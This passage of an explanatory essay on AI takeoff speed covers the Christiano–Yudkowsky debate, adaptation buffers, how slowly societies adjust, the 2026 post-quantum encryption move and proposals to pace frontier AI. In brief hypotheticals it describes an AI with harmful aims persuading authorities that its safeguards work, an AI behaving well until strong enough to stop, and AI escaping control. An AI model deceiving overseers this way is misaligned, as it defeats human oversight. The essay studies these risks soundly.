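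Christiano replied that some places might refuse to build things, but that the whole world was unlikely to. He said AI could help people make factories, solar panels, robots, computer chips and mining equipment. He also expected AI companies to attract trillions of dollars in investment.

Yudkowsky's deeper objection is that a slightly worse technology can be far less useful. Nobody launched a currency a year before Bitcoin with 95 per cent of its ideas and a tenth of its transactions. Chimpanzees have brains about a third the size of ours, but they have made no progress towards reaching the Moon. Christiano answers that evolution was not selecting chimpanzees for their ability to develop technology, whereas AI companies are trying to make every model as useful as possible, so he expects them not to miss a large, easy improvement.

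That answer is reasonable for products that many companies compete to improve, and the steady growth of AI revenue since the debate fits it. It is weaker for an unusual prototype that only one laboratory thinks worth building. Yudkowsky gives the Wright brothers' aeroplane and the first nuclear reactor as examples.

They also disagreed about AI that improves AI. Yudkowsky compared it to a nuclear chain reaction, which dies out if each neutron produces 0.999 new ones on average and explodes if it produces 1.001. Christiano expected AI to double the productivity of the entire field of AI research at some point, with all the real bottlenecks included, then to double it again perhaps six months later, and again three months after that. Astral Codex Ten sided mainly with Christiano, arguing that AI already helps researchers a little and that predicting a sudden jump requires more evidence than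 predicting continued gradual progress.

Christiano conceded that a sudden takeoff would be very likely if people refused or were unable to use AI to speed up AI research, and then one day started. In that case, slow adoption would make takeoff more abrupt, because unused abilities would build up and then take effect all at once.

Yudkowsky and Christiano struggled to find a bet that could be settled in time, since both expected fairly steady growth in the near future. They considered betting on whether world output would grow by 10 per cent in a single year "before doom". Yudkowsky agreed that such growth, if AI clearly caused it, would fit Christiano's prediction much better than his own. It has not happened yet, as both would have expected.

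### Output and the point of no return

Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, thinks people should stop judging takeoff by economic output. In *Against GDP as a metric for timelines and takeoff speeds*, he argues that they should focus on the *point of no return*, when people lose most of their ability to reduce the risk from AI. Growth could speed up before that point or years after it.

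Growth could come too late in several ways. An AI that costs a million dollars a day to run is too expensive to replace office workers, but a political faction might still pay for it. Conquest can also be quicker than building factories, as when Cortés conquered Mexico in two years. Rival governments might keep their best AI secret and off the market. An AI with harmful aims might not need to conquer anything if it could convince the authorities that its safeguards worked and that its critics were paranoid.

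Kokotajlo describes a case where everybody can see AI coming, but economic growth doesn't speed up beforehand. Profitable AI products alarm the public, many companies compete, and people learn about the dangers from small failures. But each product takes several years to spread widely enough to affect world output. By then, much more powerful AI exists, and growth jumps from 3 per cent a year to 300 per cent, with no period at around 30 per cent in between. By Christiano's test, this would be a fast takeoff, even though people had years of other evidence.

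A takeoff could also be slow by Christiano's test even if people lost control at the start. A government might seize the country's computing centres and build a human-level AI that costs $10,000 for each hour of thought. The AI could outmanoeuvre its opponents quickly but be too expensive to transform the economy for years, so world output might still double over four years before it doubled in one.

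Kokotajlo's historical example is less convincing. He pointed out that European empires ruled most of the Americas and dominated the oceans by 1700, before world growth had noticeably accelerated. Christiano objected that growth in Europe was already unusual by then. Britain's population grew by 0.39 per cent a year from 1500 to 1700, compared with 0.14 per cent over the previous five centuries. Kokotajlo accepted that the example supported his argument less than he had thought, and that output in the leading countries is a better guide than world output.

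His general point depends only on a delay between what AI can do and what firms do with it. Suppose that capabilities takeoff lasts about three years, roughly as Davidson forecasts, and that AI doubles the output of the work it is used for. If people use it for 6 per cent of work at the start, and its use spreads as fast as that of electric motors did, they would use it for about 9 per cent by the end. World output would then be roughly 3 per cent higher than if use had stayed at 6 per cent. Economists could easily mistake that extra 1 per cent a year for an ordinary boom.

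If AI research moves fast but firms take decades to adopt AI, growth figures would therefore give little warning that AI is becoming dangerous. The years of visibly strange growth that Christiano expects would require firms to adopt AI much faster than they adopted electricity, or to get large gains from each new model almost at once.

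## The argument that a gradual takeoff leaves time to adapt

Growth figures may give little warning of dangerous AI, but people can also watch the AI systems themselves. Many who hope for a takeoff of years rather than days expect people to notice problems while still mild and respond before more dangerous systems arrive.

OpenAI has long used this argument to defend its release policy. In the 2023 essay "Planning for AGI and Beyond", its chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that a gradual transition would give people and institutions time to understand AI, adapt the economy and pass regulation. He argued that the company should therefore release its systems as it builds them, so that the public never has to absorb several years of progress at once.

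OpenAI tried gradual release in 2019, when it published its GPT-2 model in four sizes over nine months. More recently it announced a wide release of its Astra model but said that only trusted testers would get the strongest hacking abilities at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Gradual release helps only with dangers that begin when outsiders get the model, not with an AI that is already dangerous inside the laboratory.

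### Adaptation buffers

In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner applies the argument to criminals and terrorists. The first AI that can help a novice attack a power grid will probably be so expensive that only a few companies have it. Matching it then gets cheaper every year, until almost anyone can afford to. Toner uses the term *adaptation buffer* for the time between when experts foresee a dangerous ability and when attackers get it.

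Suppose experts foresee an ability a year before it exists, and attackers get it two years after. The buffer is then three years. It grows to four if companies delay wide release by a year, or if experts foresee the ability a year earlier. Toner favours both, but thinks that trying to permanently keep such an ability from spreading would fail and would require increasingly intrusive surveillance.

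The cost of matching an old model can fall fast. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) reports that the computing for OpenAI's GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020, and two years later another company offered the same performance for a tenth of the cost. At that rate, matching a model that cost $1 billion would cost $10 million after four years and $100,000 after eight. Attackers may not have to wait that long, because they can use a model someone else has trained. For example, Meta's Llama leaked online a week after the company offered it to researchers.

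Recent warnings about hacking imply a much shorter buffer. In June 2026, intelligence agencies said "The timeline is not years, it is months", according to NTD's *AI-Powered Cyberattacks on Advanced Systems May Be Months Away, Intel Agencies Warn*. In August, more than 100 companies gave hospitals, water plants and other organisations the same estimate, Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026) reports. By the start of December, people had attributed a spate of hacks to AI or suspected that AI was involved, according to Landymore's *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast* (2026).

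Toner acknowledges that somebody could discover a technique that turns models already in wide use into much better hackers, which would leave no buffer. If several such threats arrived within a few years, along with economic and political turmoil, Toner thinks our chances would be poor. The idea also doesn't cover AI that escapes human control, because people have long experience with dangerous tools but none with machines more capable than themselves.

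### Avoiding, defending and remedying

How people should use a buffer depends on where they can interrupt the harm. Bernardi and colleagues divide harm from AI into a use, an initial harm and a wider impact. For example, a criminal might use AI to write convincing emails to a weapons company's staff, get into its computers, and sell its weapon designs to a hostile government. People can make the use less likely (*avoidance*), stop it from succeeding (*defence*) or limit the damage afterwards (*remedy*).

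| Response | Stolen weapon designs | Fake videos in an election |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidance | Hide staff contact details | Make election interference a crime |
| Defence | Train staff and restrict access to sensitive files | Verify where videos come from |
| Remedy | Keep false designs among the real ones | Investigate, and if necessary rerun the election |

Remedies can come late and still do some good. Trade Adjustment Assistance was years late for most of the workers it reached, yet those who received it earned more over the following decade. But avoidance and defence have to be in place before the harm occurs, and nobody can remedy a catastrophe that kills most people or permanently removes them from power.

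The argument from gradual takeoff holds only if mild problems resemble severe ones closely enough for people to prepare the right defence. This is plausible for hacking, where the same flaw may let an attacker steal a customer database or disable a power grid. It is less plausible for an AI that behaves well until it is strong enough to stop, because people would see no early problems to fix.

Societies can also be slow to act on a problem after they notice it. Bernardi and colleagues point out that governments took decades to act against smoking after its dangers were widely understood. The delay led to many deaths, but people could still act at the end of it.

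### A century of technology in a decade

In Forethought's paper on the intelligence explosion, the philosophers William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse argue that AI could produce a century of technological progress in under ten years. They illustrate this by imagining the years from 1925 to 2025 happening ten times as fast. Scientists discover nuclear fission in mid-1926 and test an atomic bomb about 200 days later. The Cuban missile crisis lasts 31 hours, and President Kennedy has 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet ultimatum. His brother Robert, who took part in the real negotiations, thought a decision made within twenty-four hours would have been quite different and much riskier.

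If people also thought, argued and voted ten times as fast, the same history would happen sooner. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry about *asymmetric acceleration*, in which technology speeds up and people do not. They suggest imagining the same century of inventions at its normal pace, but with everyone awake for only one hour and forty minutes a day. People would have a tenth of their ordinary waking time to understand each new weapon or medicine and decide what to do about it.

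The partial-adjustment rule leads to the same conclusion. With a time constant $\tau$ of ten years, society would be 83 per cent adapted to a target that grew by 2 per cent a year, but 33 per cent adapted to one that grew by 20 per cent.

The thought experiment probably exaggerates the difficulty in one respect, because a government facing ten times as many problems can hire more officials to work in parallel, which people who are asleep cannot do. But hiring doesn't help much when one president has to decide or a legislature has to debate. MacAskill and Moorhouse also expect progress to be uneven, with mathematics and computer science speeding up more than fields that need slow experiments, such as drug development. A new way to break into computers could then arrive much sooner than a new vaccine.

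### Four takeoffs compared with past adjustments

The table compares takeoffs of four lengths, using Bostrom's sense of "takeoff", with adjustments from the past century. "Yes" means that an adjustment that started on the first day of takeoff and went at its past pace would reach the stated point before takeoff ended.

| Adjustment | Time needed | 1 year | 3 years | 10 years | 30 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
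| Laid-off workers in Connecticut regain half of their lost earnings | 6 years | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| The same workers regain nine-tenths, at the same pace | 20 years | No | No | No | Yes |
| Unemployment in American states returns to normal, before 1990 | 5 to 7 years | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Places hit by Chinese imports close half the gap in employment rates | 17 years | No | No | No | Yes |
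| Large firms get most of the benefit from computers | 4 to 7 years, perhaps more | No | No | Probably | Yes |
| Factories near cheap power make nine-tenths of their productivity gain | Up to 25 years | No | No | Perhaps | Yes |
| EU duties for high-risk AI go from proposal to planned start | 6½ to 7½ years | No | No | Yes | Yes |
| Trade Adjustment Assistance goes from proposal to first approval | 15 years | No | No | No | Yes |
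| American pandemic payments go from proposal to first deposit | About a month | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only the emergency payments fit into the one-year or three-year column. Those columns are the concerning ones because Davidson gives about even odds that a capabilities takeoff would last less than three years.

Even the "yes" entries are generous, because a gradual takeoff keeps producing new problems until its last day. Suppose the need to adapt grows steadily from nothing to its full size over $D$ years. Solving the partial-adjustment rule for that case gives the share of the adaptation that people have completed when takeoff ends:

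$$1 - \frac{\tau}{D}\left(1 - e^{-D/\tau}\right)$$

If $\tau$ is three years, as it is for unemployment in the older state data, the share adapted is 37 per cent after a three-year takeoff and 71 per cent after a ten-year one. If $\tau$ is 25 years, as it is for employment in places exposed to Chinese imports, the share is 6 per cent after a three-year takeoff, 18 per cent after a ten-year one and only 42 per cent after a thirty-year one.

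A takeoff that AI forecasters would call gradual would be over before jobs and local economies had done most of their adjusting. Stretching it from one year to three would still help, because governments would at least have time to send people money to live on, though this wouldn't find them new work.

### How many people have to act

Most of the adjustments in the table required thousands or millions of separate decisions. Workers had to retrain or move, and employers had to open somewhere else. Preventing a catastrophe may take far fewer people. A handful of companies train the most capable AI models, and a fairly small number make most of the world's synthetic DNA, which a terrorist might need to build a virus. If the right few dozen organisations act in time, it may not matter that most of the economy takes decades longer to adapt.

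This is the best reply to the evidence in the table, but having few organisations to persuade does not guarantee speed. Only a few countries could have built nuclear weapons in the 1950s, and limiting their spread still took decades of diplomacy, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* points out. The countries disagreed about what they wanted, which is much harder to overcome than a shortage of staff.

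It also matters whether a defence needs every organisation to comply. If nine in ten DNA companies check their orders for dangerous sequences, a determined terrorist will look for the tenth. A defence against hacking can work without full compliance, because each hospital that fixes its software protects its own patients even if other hospitals do nothing. But there are many thousands of hospitals, so getting them all to do this is more like the slow spread of electric motors than a decision by a few companies.

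If workers adjust slowly, society could also be slower to respond to other problems. Bernardi and colleagues warn that a major disruption to jobs could cause instability that is harder to deal with than the job losses themselves. A government facing mass unemployment would have less attention to spare for laboratory safety.

### The move to new encryption

In December 2026, a small group of organisations had to respond quickly to a danger that AI had uncovered. Anthropic and OpenAI jointly announced on the 5th that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the mathematics that protects the internet (Anthropic 2026). They had told the American government first and were withholding the details. They said that the public faced no immediate threat and that the weaknesses did not affect the newer "post-quantum" encryption standards.

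Both companies now aim to finish moving their own systems to those standards in the first half of 2027, and earlier for critical systems, rather than several years from now as they had planned. On 2 December the government had called for a faster move, and eight companies, including Amazon, Apple, Google and Microsoft, backed the call the same day in Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026).

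This closely matches Toner's description of an adaptation buffer. The companies with the best models found the problem before they released those models, kept it from attackers and used the time to start a defence. If they keep to the new schedule, they will finish defending their own systems about seven months after the announcement, which would fit within even a one-year takeoff.

They could move so fast mainly because others had spent years preparing. NIST, the American standards agency, began its search for new encryption methods in 2016 because it was worried that quantum computers might one day break the older ones. It published the first finished standards in 2024, and the government had aimed to complete most of the change by 2035. So when AI found the weaknesses, the replacement already existed and organisations were installing it. Counting from 2016, the response will have taken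 more than ten years.

The timing was lucky because the world was already changing its encryption. The cryptographer Matthew Green made this point in July 2026, after Anthropic's AI had found a serious weakness in HAWK, a candidate for a later standard. In a comment quoted by Willison (2026), he said there could hardly be a better time for AI to become good at breaking encryption, unless it broke the replacements too. If the same discoveries had come in 2015, the companies would have had nothing to move to.

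The hardest work also remains. Anthropic and OpenAI run modern systems with expert staff, whereas a water company may depend on equipment that nobody can update remotely. New encryption also cannot protect messages that spies have already copied and stored. The case shows that a few capable organisations can decide within days to adopt a defence that is ready, but it is too early to say how fast everyone else will follow.

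### Whether AI can speed up the response

AI may also help people protect themselves faster. The companies that warned of hacking in August wrote that AI was already helping defenders fix weaknesses that had built up over years. Insurance Journal's *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge Cyber Defense Action as AI Models Improve* (2026) reports that they called the time before attackers catch up a "defenders' window". If defenders have better models than attackers, they can find and repair a flaw before anyone exploits it. But organisations still have to install the repair, and an attacker needs to find only one that hasn't.

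Laws would be harder to speed up. The EU's rules for high-risk AI are due to take effect six and a half years after they were proposed. If a quarter of that time went on drafting and analysis that AI could do instantly, the process would still take just under five years, because legislators would still have to negotiate and companies would still have to comply. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect AI advisers to help governments a good deal, but think that the speed of human brains and the schedules of institutions would still slow decisions.

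AI can also help officials only if they use it. MacAskill and Moorhouse therefore want governments to remove rules that needlessly prevent officials from using AI, and to build tools for forecasting and negotiation before takeoff begins. A ministry that needs ten years to adopt AI would get little help from it in a three-year takeoff. Anyone who expects AI to help slow institutions keep up has to assume that those institutions will adopt it much faster than most have adopted other technologies.

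### Slowing AI down

Another way to gain time is to lengthen the takeoff. In November 2026, Pachocki's *Perplexity and Intelligence* proposed perplexity, the measure of how well a model predicts text, as a shared basis for lengthening it. On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods and human abilities improve, but a laboratory would have to show it had adequate safeguards before passing each one. OpenAI suggested basing the first limit on whether people can still monitor what models do.

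Constantin (2026) notes in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that the proposal does not specify a figure for the first limit, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules.

Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December. He offered to work with OpenAI on shared measures and published Anthropic's figures, but argued that using perplexity as a limit has serious drawbacks. Such a limit would cover only the first stage of training, which would give laboratories a reason to push harder on reinforcement learning, and that brings its own safety problems. Lorica notes that laboratories could also use the waiting time to find better ways to train.

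In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov estimates how much progress would continue under a cap. Among models that anyone can download, those with the same perplexity have improved about 52 per cent as fast as the best ones (95 per cent confidence interval 35 to 75). If the same holds for the leading companies, which Ivanov stresses is far from certain, a cap would at most halve the speed of AI progress. A three-year takeoff would then last at most six years, just long enough for some of the quicker adjustments in the table. A one-year takeoff would last up to two years, which would not leave time for any additional adjustments.

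A cap on AI progress could also end in a sudden jump. In *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026) point out that researchers would keep discovering better methods they were not allowed to use. If a company broke the limit or governments relaxed it, AI could jump most of the way to where it would have been without the limit. A laboratory could also cheat, for example by training a very capable model that never wrote the letter Z, which would have infinite perplexity and so pass any limit. Larsen, Lifland and Westover still support the proposal. They argue that a later jump is worse than no limit only if it does more harm than the extra time prevents, and that auditors could catch the crudest tricks.

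*How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?* (Westover and Sheffield, 2026) instead proposes limiting the computing power companies use to make AI more capable, leaving them free to use the rest for safety research. For this to work, auditors would need a definition of capabilities work that companies can't escape by renaming their projects.

Anthropic's chief executive announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) that the company would wait 14 days after training each new frontier model before using it to improve later ones. He wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, according to *AI* (Parekh, 2026). *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (Häggström, 2026) calls 14 days hopelessly inadequate and supposes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of models separate the start of rapid self-improvement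 from extremely powerful AI. Six waits of 14 days would add up to 12 weeks, and six waits of 60 to 90 days to between 12 and 18 months. The actual delay would be shorter, since researchers could keep working with the previous model during each wait.

None of this would give a laid-off worker time to recover, but a few months can help when a defence is nearly ready. Anthropic also postponed training its next model by at least six weeks, mainly to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment. And 12 to 18 months would be more than enough for the two companies' planned move to new encryption.

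In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. Because the United States is not that far ahead of China, he concludes that such a slowdown would probably need an international agreement, and he wants AI research to pause while governments negotiate one. Amodei thinks a pause is neither feasible nor desirable, partly because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first.

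An agreement would itself be a slow response of the kind in the table, unless governments treated it as an emergency. The limits on nuclear weapons were somewhat enforceable because making a bomb requires enriched uranium, which is hard to produce. Advanced chips are a partial equivalent for frontier AI. Toner notes that training it may take hundreds of thousands of them, but inspectors would have to act before more efficient methods made so many unnecessary.
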